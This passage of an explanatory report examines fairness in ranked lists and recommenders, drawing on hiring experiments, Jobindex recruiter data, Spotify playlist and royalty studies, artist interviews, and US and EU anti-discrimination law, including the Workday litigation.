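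When the second list was in TaskRabbit's order, employers already gave women nearly half of their choices. Sühr and colleagues think the fair ranking added little because some employers were already trying to balance men and women. In a sample of longer written explanations, about 12% of participants said they had done so. Det-Greedy still raised women's average share of first choices on this list from 36% to 56%.

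Views about who suits a job also persisted, so a man and a woman with the same record in the same place did not have the same chance of being chosen. The team repeated the experiment with the genders swapped, giving three men the records and places of the three women. With Det-Greedy, the men did better than the women had for moving jobs (30.9% of all choices, compared with 28.5%), but worse for event staffing (27.6% and 32.4%) and shopping (28.7% and 32.9%).

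The participants were not spending their own money, and only a 15-cent bonus supposedly depended on their choices. Real employers might study the records more carefully, which would probably weaken the effect of rank. But employers often have far more than ten candidates and may never reach the second page, which would strengthen the effect.

### Balanced shortlists

A good position on a list helps only the people who are on it. In *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when a shortlist has a larger share of women than the occupation does. More than 4,900 people each saw eight fictional candidates, of whom two, four or six were women, and picked four to recommend to a friend. The team wrote the profiles to be equally strong, assigned men's and women's names to them at random and shuffled the order.

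When half the candidates were women, participants' choices did not differ significantly from chance in 10 of 14 occupations. They chose women as plumbers 50% of the time, although women make up 3.5% of plumbers in the United States. But they preferred women as obstetrician-gynaecologists, choosing them 60% of the time, and as nannies, choosing them 58% of the time. Changing the number of women on the shortlist did not remove these preferences. Participants preferred men as urologists and dermatologists, but by smaller margins.

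Peng and colleagues found no significant gender preference in participants' first choices for any occupation. They suggest that people pick their top candidate on competence, and that bias affects later choices, when the decision gets harder. The evidence for this is weak. Each occupation's balanced shortlist had only 100 first choices, so even a split of 59 to 41 was not statistically significant.

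The results suggest that in many occupations, women's main difficulty is reaching the shortlist. But participants may have shown less prejudice to researchers than employers show in private, and real candidates are rarely equally strong. A site also can't fill half of every plumbing shortlist with women when so few plumbers are women.

### Recruiters with and without a recommender

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied professional recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. The recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about a vacancy. Since 2023, a recommender has shown them 100 candidates at the start, whom they can consider or ignore before searching for themselves.

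The study covers 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025, for which recruiters contacted candidates 1.35 million times. The search results hide candidates' names, photos and gender. Kaya and Bogers took gender from what candidates had once told the site or inferred it from first names. They then calculated:

gender ratio = share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted / share of men whom they contacted

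A ratio of 1 means women and men were equally likely to hear from a recruiter. The ratio for the recommender alone is based on its top suggestions for each job, using the same number of suggestions as the number of people the recruiter contacted for that job.

| Candidates | Gender ratio |
|---|---|
| Recommender's top suggestions alone | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
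| Contacted by recruiters who considered the recommendations | 0.854 |
| – from the recommended list | 0.791 |
| – from the recruiters' own searches afterwards | 0.876 |

Women were therefore worst off with the recommender alone and best off when recruiters used it and then ran their own searches. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recommender learned biases from the years when recruiters could see names and photos.

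They attribute the combination's advantage partly to the care recruiters take. Recruiters working without the recommender had a ratio of 0.687 for the candidates they viewed and 0.813 for those they contacted. Among candidates who appeared on their screen, they were about 18% more likely to contact a woman than a man. This suggests that showing these recruiters more women would have led to more contacts with women, unlike with the prejudiced employer in Patro and colleagues' example.

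Kaya and Bogers also think that seeing the recommended list influenced the searches that followed, perhaps because recruiters wanted a more diverse set of candidates. But with names and gender hidden, recruiters would have found it difficult to balance the set deliberately. Alternatively, the list may have supplied many of the suitable men first, so later searches among the remaining candidates turned up more women.

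Nor is it certain that the recommender caused any of the improvement, because recruiters decided for each job whether to use it. They often based this on the industry and on how hard the vacancy seemed to fill. The recommender's own suggestions indicate that the two sets of jobs differed. Their ratio was 0.710 in the jobs where recruiters considered them and 0.699 over all jobs, which implies about 0.68 in the jobs where recruiters skipped them. The recommender worked the same way throughout, so this difference of about 0.03 probably comes from the jobs. It could account for most of the gap of 0.041 between 0.813 and 0.854. (The paper's text gives that gap as 0.063, which is actually the difference between 0.813 and the 0.876 for later searches.)

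Jobindex could settle the question by hiding the recommendations for a random half of jobs. Without that experiment, the study gives stronger evidence that recruiters improved on the recommender's suggestions than that using it made their searches better.

The main ratios compare women with men across the whole database, so they also depend on which industries were hiring. But women were under-represented in most fields even relative to their share of the CVs in that field. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 for childcare, where women had 64% of the CVs. Women did better than men in only 13 of 87 fields, including executive management.

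The study found no sign that contacting more women made the lists less useful. About 15% of contacted candidates replied positively, and this share was very slightly higher for jobs with a higher gender ratio. Jobindex does not know who the employers hired, so the study could not measure whether more women got jobs.

### Playlists, plays and income

Aguiar and Waldfogel (2025) used Spotify data from 2017 to 2020 and found that placing a song on the site's new-music playlists causes a large increase in streams. Independent labels' share of this promotion rose from 38% to 55%, which helps to explain why major labels' share of Spotify's royalty payments fell. Compared with playlists run by the major labels, Spotify's playlists promoted new independent songs more than their later success justified. A platform can therefore move income towards a group of providers even when it doesn't promote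 the items most likely to succeed.

The size of the effect depends on the artist and the audience. UNSW BusinessThink's *How playlists shape music streaming revenue and demand* describes a study where gains could be much larger for previously little-known artists and songs. The gains also depended on how well a song fitted the playlist, measured by how often it had appeared alongside the same songs on other playlists. Streams rose by 12.4% for the best-fitting fifth of songs and by 3.9% for the worst-fitting fifth.

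How much artists earn from extra plays depends on how the platform pays them. *Monotonicity in streaming problems* (2026) notes that platforms commonly pay out about 70% of subscription revenue and describes two ways to divide it. The pro-rata method pools the money and divides it among artists in proportion to their total plays. The user-centric method divides each subscriber's money among the artists that subscriber played.

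Suppose two subscribers each contribute €7. One plays artist A 90 times, and the other plays artist B 10 times. B then gets ten more plays, either from the first subscriber, who discovers B on a playlist, or from the second subscriber.

| B's plays | B's income, pro-rata | B's income, user-centric |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the fan | €1.40 | €7.00 |
| 10 from the fan and 10 from a new listener | €2.55 | €7.70 |
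| 20 from the fan | €2.55 | €7.00 |

Under the pro-rata method, B's earnings don't depend on who plays the song, but under the user-centric method, B earns more only by reaching new listeners. Two artists with the same extra exposure can therefore earn different amounts from it, even if listeners like both equally.

### What artists say they want

Plays and royalties may still not build a career. For *Amplifying Artists’ Voices*, Dinnissen and Bauer (2023) held 14 interviews with 17 artists in the Netherlands. Several said certain playlists almost guarantee thousands of plays, but one described colleagues with huge numbers of plays who had no bookings or social media followers. Some blamed the way people use playlists, often on shuffle and in the background, which gives listeners little reason to find out who is playing.

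Most of the artists wanted more control over which of their songs the platform recommends and to whom. One would have liked to reach fans of a similar band before a tour. Many also wanted to know why the system recommends their music, and most favoured more promotion for new acts. They did not expect equal exposure for everyone. Several said some music isn't worth recommending, and many thought platforms should consider what listeners want.

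The artists disagreed about whether platforms should promote women and non-binary artists. In seven of the interviews they wanted this, in five they opposed selecting music by gender, and in two they were undecided. One woman objected that women are not "helpless children" who need constant favours. By contrast, the nine musicians whom Ferraro, Serra and Bauer interviewed for *What is fair?* (2021) all supported such promotion. Both samples are too small to show what most artists think, but they do show that a platform can't assume women artists all want the same remedy.

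Smith (2025) observes in *Measuring the Immeasurable* that researchers rarely involve the people affected when they choose a definition of fairness. Researchers have paid more attention to exposure than to bookings or loyal fans, perhaps partly because only exposure is easy to calculate from a ranking.

### What each remedy can deliver

Correcting relevance scores should help most when users can see that a provider deserved a higher rank. The women in the second TaskRabbit list had good records but ranked low, and their share of first choices rose by about 20 percentage points when they moved up. Correcting for users' prejudice will help less, because those users still decide whom to hire.

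A guarantee of places has to apply near the top of the list as well as to the whole page. Every TaskRabbit list already had three women among its ten workers, so requiring three women on the page would have changed nothing. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that a minimum for the page could make a large difference where there would otherwise be no women, as on many shortlists of plumbers.

Rules for proportional or equal exposure would be more useful if they counted attention from interested users at a time when it can help. Saito and Joachims' measure of impact, the expected number of interested users who see an item, does part of this. A site could go further and aim for equal results. If a tenth of interested listeners refuse artist B because she is a woman, she needs 52.6% of the two artists' combined attention to get as many clicks as an equally appealing man. But the site would have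 to know how many listeners refuse. On a job site, the same rule would also show women to employers more often partly because other employers had rejected them.

The playlist evidence supports giving priority to the providers with the least exposure, since promotion can do more for an unknown artist than for a famous one. It also suggests that the platform should choose the audience carefully, because showing an artist to people who dislike that style of music will raise the artist's exposure figures without bringing many listeners.

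The TaskRabbit experiment weakens the case for ranking by relevance alone, because it shows that the order of results affects whom employers choose. A random order more than doubled women's share of first choices for moving jobs, even though the workers and their records were the same. Employers looked past the order when one worker had completed hundreds more tasks than another, so the order matters most when candidates are closely matched.

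## May a platform use providers' group membership, and does it know it?

The order of a list affects whom employers choose, so a site has good reason to correct a biased order. But it can guarantee women places on the list or equal exposure only if it knows which providers are women and the law lets it use that information. The law that protects job applicants from discrimination also limits what a site can do for a disadvantaged group. That law mostly does not cover artists and journalists.

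### American hiring law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 allows two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a group, like the diploma requirement in *Griggs*. A site risks a disparate treatment claim from men if it moves women up a list, but it risks a disparate impact claim from women if it leaves biased scores alone.

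A disparate impact case has three steps. The applicant has to show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If that defense succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

The best-known test for a disparity is the four-fifths rule, from guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, it is a warning sign if a group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. In the earlier hiring example, recruiters hired 30% of the men and 24% of equally qualified women. They pass, because the ratio is exactly 80%. Kaya and Bogers stress that the figure is only a rule of thumb and may not suit Europe.

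The rule also fits rankings badly, because the result depends on how far down the list an employer goes. When the six applicants are sorted by score, the ratio is zero if the employer interviews the top three, 67% if it interviews the top five, and 100% if it interviews all six.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent bias audit and publish a summary. For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum for the ratio between these shares, and the ratio can miss unequal exposure. Suppose men hold the first 25 and last 25 places in a list of 50 men and 50 women. Half of each group is above the median, so the ratio is 1, even though the first page has no women.

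Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). But a state audit in December 2025 found weak enforcement. The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible problems among the same companies.

Companies that supply ranking software may be liable as well as employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says that screening tools from the software company Workday unlawfully rejected his applications for more than 100 jobs. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) describes a ruling that let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acts as its customers' agent when they delegate part of their hiring to its software. Global Payroll Association's *[US] Judge denies Workday’s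 application to dismiss hiring bias allegations* (2026) reports that the judge again refused to dismiss most of the claims in June 2026.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case. To belong, they must show that Workday's tools "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, so a low place in a list might be enough to support a claim. In November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up this group and to refuse wider classes that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports the company's arguments that it "made none of the decisions" and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined. A hearing is due on March 9, 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated.

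### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Private lawsuits like Mobley's matter more now because the federal government has largely stopped bringing such cases. A 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to drop the disparate impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

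The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further on June 9, 2026, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. The opinion calls the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent. In the office's view, this pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued. Under its reading, an employer would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

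That would make a ranking much easier to defend. A site could say that its scores are meant to predict which candidates recruiters will contact, which is a rational purpose even if prejudice affects whom they contact. Under *Griggs*, an employer had to show a link to job performance, and predicting whom recruiters will contact doesn't show that link.

However, the opinion isn't law, and employers can still lose disparate impact cases, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out. The EEOC may soon rescind parts of the guidelines. The National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, but that it had not yet issued a final rule. The proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The statute's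 three-step test would still apply after the rescission.

### Auditing, training and reordering

A platform can use group data to audit a ranking, to train the model behind it or to reorder the people in it. Auditing carries the least legal risk because it changes nobody's place in the ranking, and Local Law 144 requires it. But an audit can produce evidence for a lawsuit, which gives companies a reason to avoid auditing.

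Reordering carries the most risk. When LinkedIn's Det-Greedy method moves a woman above a man to meet a target, the man can argue that he would have kept his place if he were a woman. Title VII also forbids adjusting the scores on "employment related tests" by race or sex when selecting or referring applicants. For the six applicants, equal exposure has the same effect as adding 0.03 to every woman's score. If a court treated a relevance score as a test, both that bonus and a correction that raises women's scores to offset employers' prejudice could be unlawful.

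Training is harder to classify. The penalty that Beutel and colleagues tested uses group labels while the model learns, but the finished model ranks people without them. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters did better on it. But the Court also wrote that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. Training a model looks more like designing a test than like discarding its results.

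This distinction could disappear under the Office of Legal Counsel's argument that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a site could break the law by choosing a model because it ranks Black applicants higher. It could also break the law by promoting the least-seen providers to help one race, even though this needs no group labels. But under the third step of a disparate impact case, employers are expected to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact, and they can hardly find one without comparing how groups fare.

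### When courts have allowed preferences

American courts have allowed some employers to favor a group. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a plan that reserved half the places in a training program for Black workers. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), it upheld the promotion of Diane Joyce, who had scored 73 in an interview, over Paul Johnson, who had scored 75. Women held none of the agency's 238 skilled craft jobs, and the agency considered sex as one factor among several. The two scores were proportionally about as close as those of the six applicants.

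Both rulings still stand, as J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes. But the EEOC has withdrawn its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action plans, and since July 6, 2026, employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on those guidelines as a defense, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). A fixed share of every results page also looks more like a quota than the flexible plan in *Johnson* did. A site that introduced a fixed share for American job candidates today would be taking a considerable risk.

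European law allows more use of group membership, at least for gender. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Bremen rule that gave women automatic preference over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that allowed exceptions for reasons specific to the man. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it ruled out preferring a less qualified candidate merely because the difference in merit was not too great.

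*Badeck* (2000) is the closest case to a search results page. The court accepted a rule that, where women were under-represented, employers must interview at least as many qualified women as men, or every qualified woman who applied. An interview leaves the final choice open, as a place on a results page does. The ruling supports guaranteeing places for qualified women more than moving less relevant candidates up the results. But the case concerned a public employer's interviews, and a court might treat the order of a commercial site's results differently.

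### European rules for hiring tools and rankings

The EU's AI Act classifies tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their developers must examine training data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest.

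Patro and colleagues feared in 2022 that the data minimisation principle in the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, could stop platforms from collecting gender or race and so make fairness methods impossible to use. The AI Act helps with this problem by letting developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This exception covers hiring tools but not an ordinary music recommender. The GDPR doesn't class gender as sensitive data, though its general rules still apply to it.

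Other European rules require platforms to explain their rankings. Under the Platform-to-Business Regulation, which the Commission has proposed repealing, marketplaces must tell sellers the main factors that decide their rank and why some count more than others. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users a similar explanation of their recommender systems. The largest platforms must also offer a recommendation option that doesn't rely on profiling, and assess risks to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination.

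These duties don't require a platform to share exposure fairly. A site could meet the duty to explain by stating that it ranks by past sales, even if those sales reflect prejudice. The explanation may still help a seller who has dropped in the ranking work out why.

### Artists, journalists and sellers

Title VII protects a journalist from discrimination by the newspaper that employs her, but not from a search engine that ranks her articles low. The main federal protection for independent artists and sellers is Section 1981, an older law that bars race discrimination in contracts. A Black-owned media company used it to sue the cable operator Comcast for refusing to carry its channels. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that the company had to show Comcast would have treated it differently if not for race, which is hard to prove about a ranking that combines many signals.

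People can also use Section 1981 against schemes that help Black providers. In 2024 an appeals court blocked the Fearless Fund's grant contest, which was open only to businesses owned by Black women, and the fund later closed it. A bonus in a ranking excludes nobody, so a court might treat it more leniently. Promoting women artists is less risky because Section 1981 doesn't cover sex, although some state laws do. A platform may also argue that its choice of what to recommend is protected speech, since the Supreme Court treated the curation of social media feeds that way in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

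A music service therefore has more legal freedom than a job site to promote women, but it may have less information about which artists are women.

### Where group labels come from

Platforms can ask providers to state their gender or race, but many don't, and some have stopped. Jobindex, the Danish job portal, stopped asking new job seekers for their age and gender in September 2021 because it didn't want recruiters to consider them. Kaya and Bogers then needed gender data to check whether the site treated women fairly. A site can avoid this conflict by letting auditors but not recruiters see the answers, though applicants would have to trust it to do so.

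American employers may soon hold less data too. In July 2026 the EEOC voted to propose ending the yearly reports in which larger companies count their workers by sex, race and type of job. The agency argues that the reports are unnecessary for enforcement and may even promote discrimination (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The reports wouldn't tell a job site which group an individual applicant belongs to, but they are one of the few public benchmarks for a group's share of an occupation. Federal contractors also had until September 21, 2026 to stop using the government's disability disclosure form, according to DLA Piper's *US federal*.

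The usual substitute is to guess gender from first names. Kaya and Bogers built a table from about 600,000 people who had stated their gender, then assigned everyone else the most common gender for their name. When they tested the method on people with known genders, it gave no answer for 5.5% of them and had an F1 score of 99.25 out of 100. F1 falls when a method gives wrong labels or misses members of a group.

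However, the method did not label 38% of the CVs whose owners had not stated a gender, which left 22.6% of all CVs in the database without a label. The test covered only people who had volunteered their gender, and they were probably also more likely to enter a first name. People with names that are rare in Denmark, including many immigrants, may be over-represented among those the method leaves out. The method also recognises only two genders.

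Inferences from photos can be wrong much more often for some groups than for others. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that inferred gender from faces and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Race is usually harder to infer from a name than gender is, so methods for inferring it often add information such as a person's neighborhood.

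### How wrong labels weaken a guarantee

An audit can still work when some labels are wrong. Kaya and Bogers repeated their analysis with only the people who had stated their gender and found the same trends. Wrong labels are a bigger problem for a guarantee of places, because prejudice pushes the wrongly labelled people to the top.

In an earlier example, a company picked 100 people from 500 men and 500 women of equal latent relevance. The women's scores were 30% too low, and the company reserved half the places for women. Suppose the company gets 10% of the gender labels wrong, so that its list of supposed women contains 450 women and 50 men. Because the men's scores are not reduced, about 18 of the 50 reserved places go to men.

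| Labels that are wrong | Women in the 50 reserved places | Men in the 50 reserved places |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 |
| 1% | 48 | 2 |
| 5% | 41 | 9 |
| 10% | 32 | 18 |
| 20% | 17 | 33 |

The 50 women whom the company has labelled as men get no places, because the company ranks their lowered scores against men's scores. Mislabelling also reduces the average latent relevance of the people the company picks, from 0.95 with correct labels to 0.93 with 10% wrong, although this is still better than the 0.90 it would get without a guarantee. If the company checks the result with the same labels, it will count 50 women and conclude that the rule is working.

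Jobindex's error rate of around 1% would weaken the guarantee only slightly, at least for people with a label. The company would still have to decide how to treat people without one. Women with rare names would lose the guarantee if it treated them all as men, and some men would benefit if it treated them all as women.

### What engineers say stops them

Even a platform with good labels and legal permission might still not act. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people who had built recommender systems at seven big technology companies. All of them spent 10% of their time or less on fairness. One said there was little incentive to do more at a former employer because the harm from its platform was not "so 'bad'". Most of the interviewees understood why their companies prioritized other measures.

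Lawyers joined projects at the start, when engineers requested data, and told the engineers which sensitive details they could not use in the system. The engineers liked these clear answers. Fairness teams usually arrived only after a model was in live testing, and most engineers could choose whether to follow their advice. One engineer said the team would normally just remove a feature if asked, but that anything requiring a lot of work needed a broader discussion. Companies organised this way will tend towards fairness through unawareness, despite its poor record.

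The engineers also found published methods hard to use. Most are designed for a few groups, while a large platform may have thousands, many with too little data to compare. In a typical project, the engineers wrote more than five new fairness measures. Half of the engineers had trouble reusing older measures because nobody had documented them properly. They were also reluctant to try academic remedies on a live system. One said, "If the model performance drops a lot, it is a disaster."

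LinkedIn's test found no significant change in recruiters' messages, which suggests that this fear can be exaggerated. But an engineer at a video platform can't predict what will happen there from one successful test on a job site, and Yan and colleagues cite studies in which users often preferred gender-biased recommendations even when they knew about the bias.

The interviews took place in 2022, and people who agree to talk about fairness may care about it more than their colleagues do, so the typical engineer might spend even less time on it. Smith, whose dissertation draws on five studies with over 100 participants, calls the realistic alternative "pragmatic fairness", which starts from a company's constraints and accepts an imperfect but satisfactory evaluation. A job site could, for example, ask a sample of applicants for their gender, keep the answers from recruiters and use them only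 to measure exposure. This would need few labels and would not change anyone's rank, so it avoids most of the legal risk, but it leaves a biased ranking in place until someone decides to change it.
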